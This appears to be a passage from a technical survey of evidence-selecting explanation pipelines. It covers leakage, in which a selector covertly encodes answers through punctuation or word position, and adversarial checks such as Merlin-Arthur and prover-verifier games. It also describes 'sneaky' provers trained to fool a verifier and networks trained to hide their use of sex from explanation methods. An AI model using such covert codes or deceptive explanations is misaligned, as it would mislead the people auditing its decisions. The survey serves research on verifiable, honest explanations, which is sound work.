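The proof starts with an honest selector and answerer, then has the selector drop the switch feature whenever its value falls in one particular range. The answerer takes a missing feature to mean that the value is in that range. The predictions stay the same and the evidence gets shorter, so the dishonest pair scores better. This works for any number of possible answers and for numerical answers. If the pair uses the most common range, the feature is missing more often than it would be with any other range.

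The two ranges were equally common in the tests, so a leaking pair could hide the switch feature half the time. INVASE identified the feature as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, both close to the 50% that the theory allows. However, the proof shows only that leaking codes score better, and training does not always find them.

### A formal definition

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let S be the set of selected features and x_S their values. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

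p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

Once someone knows the content of the evidence, learning that this selector chose it should not change the probability of any answer. Feature leakage applies the same idea to the values of the unselected features.

In their example, two numbers are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to add them. One possible selector behaves as follows.

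| The two numbers | Evidence shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first number is 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | The second number is 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | The second number is 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Someone who knows only that the first number is 1 should give the answers 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each. But this selector shows the first number only when both are 1, so someone who also knows how it works can be certain the answer is 2. The difference between 50% and 100% is label leakage. The selector also reveals the second number without showing it, which is feature leakage. The answerer gets every sum right after seeing only three of the eight numbers.

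Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. This severely restricts the selector. For example, if the features can take any combination of values and the selector must choose exactly one feature, its choice cannot depend on the input.

The method they propose, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), satisfies this condition by revealing features one step at a time:

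1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the features already visible.
3. If not, choose what to reveal next, again using only what is visible.
4. Repeat without ever hiding a feature again, then let the answerer predict from what is visible.

The system makes its first choice before seeing any of the input, so that choice follows the same probabilities for every input. In one small picture of clothing, the system correctly identified a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each. No other pixels could have influenced the answer or the choice of patches.

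A selector can break this condition without misleading anyone. Suppose it always returns the first sentence in a trial report that mentions deaths. Its choice reveals that no earlier sentence mentions them, which is feature leakage, but this need not indicate whether the drug worked. Label leakage is more serious for a reader who wants to verify an answer. But Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that it is hard to prevent one kind while allowing the other, because features usually correlate with labels.

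### Full stops, commas and other codes in text

In text, the selector can encode the label in the punctuation it selects, the position of the selected words or their number. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest case, the selector returns the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. This evidence is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, so it meets the usual training goals.

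Yu and colleagues also give a less clear-cut example, from a review of a cloudy beer that looks like swamp water. The method of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Yu and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy by giving the selector a predicted label before it chose its words. On the same review, this version selected a full stop followed by "looks", and "no" twice. They warned that a selector that has a label can encode it in trivial patterns, such as selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

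Degeneration leaves useful words outside the evidence, so Yu and colleagues also trained an adversary to predict the answer from the unselected words. Zheng and colleagues object that a selector could make the adversary fail by selecting all the useful words along with its code, and that the answerer could then use only the code. The extra words would make the problem harder to detect.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for evidence that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They tested whether trained systems produce such evidence by giving a separate classifier only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words, and having it predict the pipeline's answer. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH, which trains its parts one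 after another. On news articles with four topics, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the answerers used the pattern. It can also arise without a code, for example if unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. A selector that picks words only for their relevance would then still select later words in negative reviews. The lower figures for FRESH make sense, because its selector never receives feedback from the final answerer, so training doesn't favor a code between them.

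The words in these codes may have had no connection with the answer before training. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset where full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. By chance, an untrained selector may pick them slightly more often from the positive ones. The answerer then learns that a full stop suggests a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews even more often. This false correlation comes from the selector, since the probability of a positive label given a full stop is still 50% in the dataset and is higher only among the selections.

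To show how easily an answerer learns from meaningless selections, researchers trained a selector solely to keep about 10% of the text, with no reward for helping the answerer. An answerer trained on these fragments of beer reviews reached about 95% accuracy. A model trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little information about sentiment. The answerer's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training examples.

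Liu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a normally trained pipeline. They trained a second selector to find words that would make the answerer give the wrong label, and it often succeeded. After they trained the answerer to treat such words as noise, the selector's success rate fell to around 50%, close to chance.

### Training the answerer on random subsets

Leakage is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test, because encoding the answer in the choice of evidence makes predictions more accurate. Training a new answerer on the same selections doesn't help, because it can learn the code too. A model trained on complete inputs hasn't learned the code, but its answers may be arbitrary because its training included no inputs with most of their features missing.

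Jethani and colleagues propose an evaluation method, EVAL-X, that trains a separate answerer on random subsets of the input features. It keeps each feature of a training example with a probability of 50%, regardless of what the input contains. The pattern of kept features therefore carries no information about the answer, and the answerer can learn only from their values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability of each answer given any subset. Researchers can then test another pipeline's selections by measuring how well this answerer predicts from them.

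REAL-X applies the same idea to a pipeline by training its answerer on random subsets of features, never on the selector's choices. The selector then learns to pick a small set of features from which this answerer predicts well. To isolate the effect of training the answerer separately, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which is otherwise the same but trains the two networks together. The table gives the results on MNIST.

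| Method | Accuracy with its own answerer | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X did little better than guessing on the single pixels that L2X selected. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in how the answerer learns. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none, whereas REAL-X selected pixels along the digit's strokes.

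EVAL-X probably underestimates how well very small selections predict the answer. The answerer trains on images that keep half of their 784 pixels on average, so it almost never gets an image with only one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained models, one for every subset of 11 features, and found small differences. But with so few features, random sampling covers every subset many times. The 11.4% figure is therefore imprecise, although no single pixel could reliably separate ten digits.

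They also tested the methods on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. On images split about evenly between enlarged and normal hearts, L2X scored 75.0% with its own answerer and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This suggests that the repair also improved support, since the radiologists judged the evidence without regard to how the model had used it.

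On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the branching variable every time, but it also included more irrelevant features. On one dataset, these made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

Oosterhuis and colleagues nevertheless showed that REAL-X can leak. They designed a problem with only ten binary features, so they could compute the best accuracy any selector could reach without leakage at each level of selection. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. SUWR stayed within it.

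In the earlier example with two numbers, the selection can leak the answer even if the answerer has learned no code. An answerer trained on random subsets to minimise squared error predicts 1 when it sees nothing, because 1 is the average sum. A selector that sees both numbers can use their sum to decide what to show, returning nothing when the sum is 1 and both numbers otherwise. Every prediction is then exactly right, although half of the numbers stay hidden on average. Without the leak, the answerer would need both numbers every time to be this accurate.

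Ellinson and colleagues, by contrast, list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. Their test checked whether the selector included the switch feature, and REAL-X's always did. The two findings are compatible. Training on random subsets stops the answerer from learning to infer the answer from which features were selected, but a selector with access to the answer can still choose evidence that leads such an answerer to it.

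Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, takes a different approach. It fills the gaps with realistic values, so that the answerer cannot tell which features are missing. For each feature the selector outputs a number m between 0 and 1, and the answerer receives

z = m × (real value) + (1 − m) × (value drawn at random from the data)

Leakage is impossible if m is always exactly 0 or 1 and the random values fit the selected ones as well as real data would. Such values are difficult to draw, so in practice the method draws each feature's value independently. An answerer could in principle detect the unnatural combinations this can produce, but the system still identified the switch feature in more than 99.4% of cases when the features were strongly correlated.

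Intermediate values of m let information from unselected features reach the answerer, so the bottleneck is not hard. A feature counts as selected when m is above 0.5. A feature with m = 0.3 is left off the list, but 30% of its real value is still mixed into the answerer's input.

### When the wording gives the answer away

A selector that writes its own explanation can leak the answer through the explanation's phrasing. An early example is the explain-then-predict model in *e-SNLI* by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). The task is to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The first stage learned from crowd workers' explanations of the correct labels to write an explanation from the two sentences. The second stage predicted the label from that explanation alone.

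This pipeline was 81.7% accurate, compared with 84.0% for a model that predicted the label first and then explained it. When the second stage received the human explanations instead, its accuracy rose to 96.8%. Part of this gain may come from the form of the human explanations rather than from how well they support the labels. People often explain a neutral label with a sentence like "Just because a dog is running doesn't mean it is chasing a ball." The label would still be obvious if "dog", "running" and "chasing a ball" were replaced with nonsense words.

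Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that if the form of an explanation reveals the label, the second stage can ignore its content, and the first stage has in effect already made the decision. Their system therefore writes three explanations for each pair of sentences, one for each label, and another model uses them to choose the answer. Every pair gets an explanation that sounds neutral, so the presence of one doesn't reveal the label. The generators could still reveal the answer by writing better explanations for the correct label, but then the difference would at least be in how well each explanation fits the sentences.

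Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of explanation quality that accounts for this kind of leakage, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They measure how much an explanation improves a second model's accuracy at predicting the first model's answer. An explanation that states the answer would score very well on this measure, so they divide the examples into two groups, according to whether the second model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They calculate the improvement in each group and then average the two with equal weight.

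Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. Seeing the explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 60% to 100% in that group and lowers it from 60% to 55% in the other. Overall accuracy improves by 31 percentage points, but the adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, 40 and −5, or 17.5. One tested method, which writes an explanation for each candidate answer, scored about as well as human explanations. Because the score measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the answer, a model could score well with explanations that played no part in its decision.

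### The selector's own decision

Even if the choice of evidence doesn't encode the answer, the pipeline doesn't explain how the selector made that choice. Zheng and colleagues compare the evidence to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. That vector also summarises the input, and the final decision depends only on it, but few people would accept it as an explanation, because a black box produced it. Zheng and colleagues argue that evidence from an opaque selector shouldn't count as an explanation either, even though people can read it.

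One study tested how predictable selectors are by replacing one word in a film-review sentence with a near synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters judged that 91 of 100 replacements left the sentiment the same, and that the original evidence was still adequate in all 91. When the model's answer stayed the same, the selected evidence still changed in 33.5% of cases with the method of Bastings and colleagues and 22.6% with the method of Lei and colleagues. With the first method, over 70% of these changes in selection affected words other than the replaced one.

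Graduate students with machine-learning experience could not anticipate these changes. After studying ten examples, they tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40. Most of the changes involved only one word, so the new evidence may often have been about as good as the old. The study shows that people couldn't predict the selector's choices, but it doesn't show that those choices were misleading.

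Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more troubling case, the dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and also to imitate people, who would avoid giving that as a reason. It predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the evidence, and the answerer then predicts "negative" too. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" changes the answer to "positive", even though "Iran" was never in the evidence. The hard bottleneck works as designed, because the answerer never receives "Iran", but checking "disappointed" against the answer would not reveal the problem.

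Their remedy is "predict-select-verify", the answer-first order described earlier. Because the selector works after the answer is chosen, it cannot influence the answer through a code, and the evidence is presented only as support. Zheng and colleagues reject this remedy and want the selector to collect evidence for every possible answer first, then leave the answerer to weigh it. They also point out that a model may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words blanked out, which would undermine the final verification step.

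If a reader only wants support for an answer, evidence chosen after the answer is adequate, and presenting it as support is honest. But it would not reveal that the model used "Iran", because "disappointed" alone may be enough to reproduce the answer. Evidence collected before the decision is more useful to an auditor, but only if the selector is neutral, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no system whose selector worked without access to the final task. SUWR partly addresses both objections. Its choices can depend only on what it has already revealed, so "Iran" could not influence the selection without appearing in the evidence. However, the networks that make those choices are still opaque.

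A selector that has already chosen an answer can also support it by leaving out evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) analyses this problem in methods that score how important each feature is for a particular answer. In its example, a discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the full record implies a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. If the evidence omits "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

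A method with access to the correct label can provably pick evidence that predicts the label better, on average, than the full input does. A method that sees only the input cannot do this, but if it looks for evidence for its own predicted answer, it can still make that answer look too likely in individual cases. A clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes would then miss the findings against that answer.

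They recommend judging evidence by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the answers. A score based only on the predicted answer improves when that answer's probability rises from 55% to 80%, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities from the full record and those from the evidence gets worse, rising from 0 to about 0.16. Minimising this divergence discourages the selector from dropping "denies". However, it protects only evidence that affects the model's probabilities. In the trial report, the selector would include sentence 5, which reports no difference after a year, only if that sentence made the model less sure that the drug reduced deaths.

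## Adversarial training for evidence that can be checked

Ordinary training does not penalize a private code between selector and answerer, such as an early sentence for "yes" and a late one for "no". Researchers can discourage such codes by adding a second selector trained to make the answerer give wrong answers. If the question is whether a drug worked and the report shows that it failed, the second selector picks the first sentence, on how doctors assigned patients to groups, and the answerer outputs "yes". To avoid such errors, the answerer has to learn to ignore a sentence's position.

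The hostile selector also exposes bad inferences by the answerer. If the answerer treats a shorter stay in intensive care as a sign of fewer deaths, the hostile selector can pick a sentence reporting shorter stays from a trial in which deaths did not fall. Evidence that still leads the answerer to a given answer after this training should rarely appear in reports with the opposite answer.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

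*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a system with a mathematical guarantee. The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where Merlin is a powerful prover and Arthur is a limited checker who has no reason to trust him. In this system, Merlin is the helpful selector, Morgana is the hostile selector, and Arthur is the answerer. Arthur receives a piece of the input without knowing which selector sent it, and may answer "don't know".

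Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin can show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur learns this code. Morgana can exploit it by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur then classifies as an island. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so for a picture of a boat Merlin has to show something that appears only with boats.

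This differs from the adversary that Yu and colleagues used, which reads the words the selector leaves out. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed four film reviews and a selector that defeat that adversary. The selector uses the word "The" to signal that "good" or "bad" should be reversed. Each selected phrase occurs in one positive and one negative review, so the phrase itself carries no information about the verdict. Yet the answerer is always right, and the adversary does no better than chance on the unselected words.

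### From error rates to information

*Completeness* is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's evidence. *Soundness* is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur answer wrongly, so "don't know" counts as a success for Arthur. The corresponding error rates, ε_c and ε_s, are each taken for the class where the rate is higher.

The *precision* of a piece of evidence is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input it was taken from. A selector cannot raise precision by leaking the answer, because precision depends on what the evidence contains, not on why the selector chose it.

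Anyone with a labelled test set can measure the two error rates. Precision is usually out of reach, because a passage or image region large enough to support an answer rarely occurs twice. The main theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues therefore gives a minimum for the average precision of Merlin's evidence:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. κ corrects for awkward data, and α corrects for a weak Morgana. The proof is easiest to follow when all three equal 1. Suppose ε_c is 0.03 and ε_s is 0.02.

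1. Collect every piece of evidence with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a picture shows a boat.
2. At least 97% of boat pictures contain one of these pieces, because Merlin found one there.
3. At most 2% of island pictures contain one, because otherwise Morgana would have used it.
4. If each piece is distributed like the whole collection, a picture that contains it shows an island with a probability of at most 0.02 / (0.97 + 0.02), or about 0.02.
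5. Subtracting this and the 3% of pictures on which Merlin fails leaves a precision of at least 0.95.

Precision then translates into information. With two equally common classes, someone who has seen no evidence has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. After seeing evidence with precision p, the remaining uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.95, this is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29 bits. The evidence therefore carries about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit.

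Pieces of evidence differ in precision, and the theorem covers only their average. This doesn't weaken the result, because H is a concave function. By Jensen's inequality, the average of H over many values is never larger than H of their average. For example, if half the evidence had a precision of 1 and half had 0.9, the remaining uncertainty would average 0.23 bits, and the evidence would carry 0.77. The general bound is

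average information ≥ H(class) − H(average precision)

where H(class) is the uncertainty before any evidence. At an average precision of 0.95, the evidence carries *at least* about 0.71 bits.

### Where the guarantee fails

Step 4 relied on the assumption that single pieces of evidence behave like the whole collection, which is not always true. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can exploit it, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the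 class.

They call this problem *asymmetric feature correlation*, and κ measures it. Six pictures in the first class contain fish, and a given fish appears in one of them. The second class has only one picture with fish, and the same fish appears there too. Its frequency among pictures with fish is therefore 1/6 in the first class and 1 in the second, a ratio of 6. κ is the largest average ratio of this kind over all sets of evidence and both classes.

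With the error rates from the boat example, κ = 6 lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.95 to 0.86 and the guaranteed information from 0.71 to 0.42 bits. At κ = 50, the bound on precision falls below 0.5 and guarantees nothing.

Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, but Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed the number of possible pieces of evidence in one input. A selector that must return one sentence from a five-sentence report has only five options, so precision in this example would still be at least 0.88. For a 200-sentence article, this bound guarantees nothing. They conjecture that a selector would rarely find such patterns in practice, because finding them is computationally hard.

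Step 3 relied on Morgana finding any evidence that would fool Arthur. The theorem relaxes this requirement with α, which compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed when usable evidence is present. However, Morgana's task can be much harder than Merlin's. In one constructed dataset, the pictures in one class have a few non-zero pixels that add up to a fixed number. Each has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can show all the non-zero pixels, but Morgana would have to find the right subset in a crowded picture, which is an NP-hard problem. The system would look perfectly sound even though the evidence is uninformative.

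The theorem also covers only two-class problems in which the answerer sees just the evidence. An answerer that also sees the question and answers from memory could score perfectly on both completeness and soundness, whatever evidence either selector returned.

Nor does the game make the selector reveal contrary evidence, since only the helpful selector runs once training is over.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where small pieces of evidence recur often enough to measure precision. Measured precision was always above the bound. The gap was small when Merlin could show many pixels and large when Merlin could show only a few.

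Another test, on census records, imitated an employer who hires only men and wants to hide it. Merlin could show Arthur one field per person and was penalized for showing "sex". Without a soundness requirement in training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When training required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex. A heavier penalty kept that field hidden, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. Both selectors were search procedures that used the correct class, so these figures measure how well one field can convey a known answer.

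By comparison, six standard explanation methods were easy to fool. Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks to hide their use of sex. The methods then no longer highlighted sex strongly, although the networks still discriminated with over 98% accuracy.

Wäldchen and colleagues had removed the marital status and relationship fields, which correlate strongly with sex. With these fields included, Merlin could hide the sex field and still reach 71% accuracy, mostly by showing the relationship field. The theorem allows this because the relationship field is informative, and people have to decide whether using it is discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's system with their own Morgana, but this works only if the auditor's Morgana searches about as well as the company's Merlin.

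### Concepts instead of pixels

Scattered pixels are hard for people to interpret, and large images have too many pixels to search well. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses concepts instead of pixels in the game. For photographs, the pretrained model CLIP first scores how well the image matches each of 10,000 words and phrases. Each selector sends 32 of these scores to the answerer, which picks a class or abstains. To extend the theory beyond two classes, the paper treats each class as a separate two-class problem, with that class against all the others.

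The table compares this system with a pixel version of the game and with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. COCOLogic sorts photographs by logical rules about what they contain. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | Pixel version: completeness | Pixel version: soundness | Concept version: completeness | Concept version: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 83.32 | 99.99 |
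| ImageNet-1k | 76.01 | 35.06 | 99.65 | 67.04 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.80 | 42.57 | 97.70 | 75.42 | 97.87 |

Soundness alone means little. The pixel version was 96% sound on CIFAR-100 but got only 15% of the images right, and an answerer that always said "don't know" would be 100% sound. The comparison between the pixel and concept versions favours concepts, because the pixel version could show only 32 pixels of each CIFAR-100 image, while the concept scores came from a large pretrained model that had processed the whole image. Because each score was computed from the whole image, a score labelled with one concept may carry information about others.

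Turan and colleagues do not compute the information bound. They cannot estimate κ or α, and they cannot measure precision because the same 32 decimal scores almost never recur in another image. They use the theory as motivation and say it is not a causal guarantee. Their soundness figures apply to the hostile selector they trained, and a stronger one might fool the classifier more often.

They also tested whether the game stops a model from learning misleading patterns, such as grey cubes that accompany one class in the training data but not elsewhere. When all the training images followed the pattern in a three-class task, accuracy on images that lacked it was 94.2% with the game and 95.0% for a similar model without the game. After they added 105 images that broke the pattern, accuracy was 97.1% with the game and 94.8% without. The theory would predict this, because the hostile selector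 needs counterexamples, and a pattern with no exceptions in the data has perfect precision.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies a related game to document search, with a different adversary. Its "sneaky searcher" returns passages that contain enough evidence but are hard to use, so that the answerer wrongly abstains. Training against this searcher should improve completeness, but it does not directly protect against passages that support a wrong answer.

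### Written solutions and the legibility tax

In mathematics, the evidence is usually a written solution that the model produces along with its answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether training could make such solutions easier to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have since replaced.

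The researchers first trained a model on grade-school maths problems with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller scorer that rates how likely a solution is to be correct. (The literature calls this scorer the verifier.) Each round has two steps:

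1. Train the scorer to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the scorer rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the scorer rates highly.

Over the rounds, the scorer became harder to fool, and contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training rewarded solutions that convinced a small model, not people. By the end, these solutions were as easy for people to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Human accuracy did not change significantly in a variant that rewarded only high ratings, regardless of correctness, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

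The results also depended on the scorer's size. Training worked when the scorer used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the scorer used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover was weak. When the scorer was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this gap the *legibility tax*. They warned that they might have overstated it, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for the reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite its solution.

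The effect of training on legibility may also depend on the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared the legibility of models' reasoning after different kinds of training on grade-school maths. The differences were clear for Llama and Gemma models but close to zero for Qwen.

### Answering first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee built the two-model system that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, solely to get the right answer, and then left it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and writes a clear solution with the same answer. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution with a different answer. A small scorer learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

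They prove that, when all players respond optimally, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the scorer accepts exactly the solutions with correct answers. They call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the answer, a much weaker condition than reflecting how the solver reached it.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the full system got 56.9% right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%, and the original model scored 9.6%.

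The design nearly guarantees the accuracy result, since a translator that copies the solver's answer will be as accurate as the solver. The 22.3% is a less reliable measure of the tax. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier method, with different models, a different training algorithm and a modified reward. Their solver could also reason at length before the translator wrote anything, whereas the ordinary prover had no separate space for reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge this could be another main cause of the gap.

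They did not run a human study, so it is unknown whether people find the translations easier to check. Their example gives some reason for doubt. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the translator lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator lists the same two numbers and answers 126. The translator's first version was wordier but included the addition.

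The scorer or reader also has to catch the solver's mistakes, because a translator that keeps the solver's answer will write a tidy solution even when that answer is wrong. At 57.0% accuracy, 43% of the answers are wrong. Kim and Lee's training lowers the reward for convincing solutions with wrong answers, but the finished system has no correct answer to compare against. Letting the scorer question the prover may help, though *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model can reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones near the limits of its competence.

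Kim and Lee's results suggest that an answer-first system can produce answers that others can check. Readers can check whether the stated reasoning supports the answer, but not whether the solver used that reasoning. The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the scorer's rating, so it could substitute a different argument without losing reward. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit for legibility in general, which they define as letting a reader verify a solution regardless of how the model reasoned.

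That may be enough for a maths problem, since a valid derivation proves the answer however the model found it. A sentence from a trial report is different because text the system left out, such as sentence 5 in the earlier example, can change what a reader should conclude.

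## Language-model pipelines that select text, then answer

Many questions require combining several facts. When a pipeline returns only one passage, the answering stage combines the facts, and readers can't see how. Language models can write out each step of the reasoning, which gives readers more to check but also gives the model more ways to answer without relying on the evidence. The number of ways depends largely on what the answering stage can still read.

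### Selecting and inferring in turns

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of reasoning between two modules, which use the same 7-billion-parameter language model and differ only in their prompts. The selector is given the question and a list of statements, called the context, and picks a few of the statements. The inference module receives only those and writes one new statement that follows from them, which is added to the context for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the last inference is the answer.

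When the selector could write freely, it often made up facts, so the researchers had the model score each statement in the context and took the most probable one. On ten logical reasoning tasks, the system performed almost three times as well as the same model answering directly, and almost twice as well as the model with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, then trained each module separately on worked proofs. Their selector outputs only sentence labels, such as "sent 3", and ordinary software copies in the corresponding sentences. This prevents the selector from making up a sentence, though it can still pick an irrelevant one.

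They also added a *halter*, a third model that decides when to stop. After each inference, it receives the question and that inference, and outputs whether the question can now be answered. If so, a second prompt gives it the inference and the answer options but not the question, and it picks the option that best matches the inference. If the system runs out of rounds, it returns "Unknown".

One of their problems asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The options are giving pilots feedback, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft and adding runways. The context has three statements: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and more pathways in an area usually mean less congestion there. The system solves it as follows:

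1. The selector picks the first two statements.
2. The inference module concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
3. This doesn't answer the question, so the halter lets a second round begin.
4. The selector picks the new conclusion and the statement about congestion.
5. The inference module concludes that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion.
6. The halter accepts this as sufficient and picks the option of adding runways.

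Hiding the question from the halter in the last step forces it to rely on the inference, but also reduces that step to matching the inference to an answer. If the question had asked what would *not* help, the halter would still pick the runways unless the earlier modules had reached a different conclusion.

Creswell and Shanahan define what such a reasoning trace must satisfy. Let C be the context, and let step k consist of a selection sₖ and an inference iₖ.

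- The trace is *connected* if every statement in every sₖ comes from C or is an earlier inference iⱼ, with j < k.
- The trace is *valid* if it is connected and every iₖ follows logically from sₖ.

The sentence labels make the trace connected by design. For the trace to be valid, the inference module must also make no logical mistakes, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. Even the runway example isn't strictly logical, since what *usually* holds for pathways may not hold for runways.

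The guarantee also covers only the steps up to the last inference, not the halter's choice of an answer option. On EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions, the halter picked the right option only 88.8% of the time when given the dataset's own correct proofs.

As in FRESH, separate training gives the modules no incentive to develop a private code.

The full system uses another trained model to score partial traces and search for good ones. It answered 88.1% of questions correctly on ProofWriter, a set of artificial true-or-false logic problems, and 78.1% on EntailmentBankQA. On ProofWriter, accuracy fell from 99.4% for one-step problems to 63.4% for five-step problems. On EntailmentBankQA, accuracy was 83.2% when the context held only the necessary statements and 72.9% when it also held irrelevant ones.

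The staged system's accuracy doesn't seem to come from restricting what each module sees. A model that wrote the whole proof in one go, with the same kind of halter and search, scored 76.2% on the science questions with irrelevant statements, slightly above the staged system's 72.9%. But it made up facts in 40% of those problems, while the staged system made up none.

Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the systems relied on the context. On EntailmentBankQA, they replaced each problem's context with that of a different problem. On ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. The table gives accuracy without the search. EntailmentWriter is an earlier proof-writing model, which they extended to give answers.

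| System | Science questions, right context | Science questions, wrong context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged system | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Whole proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
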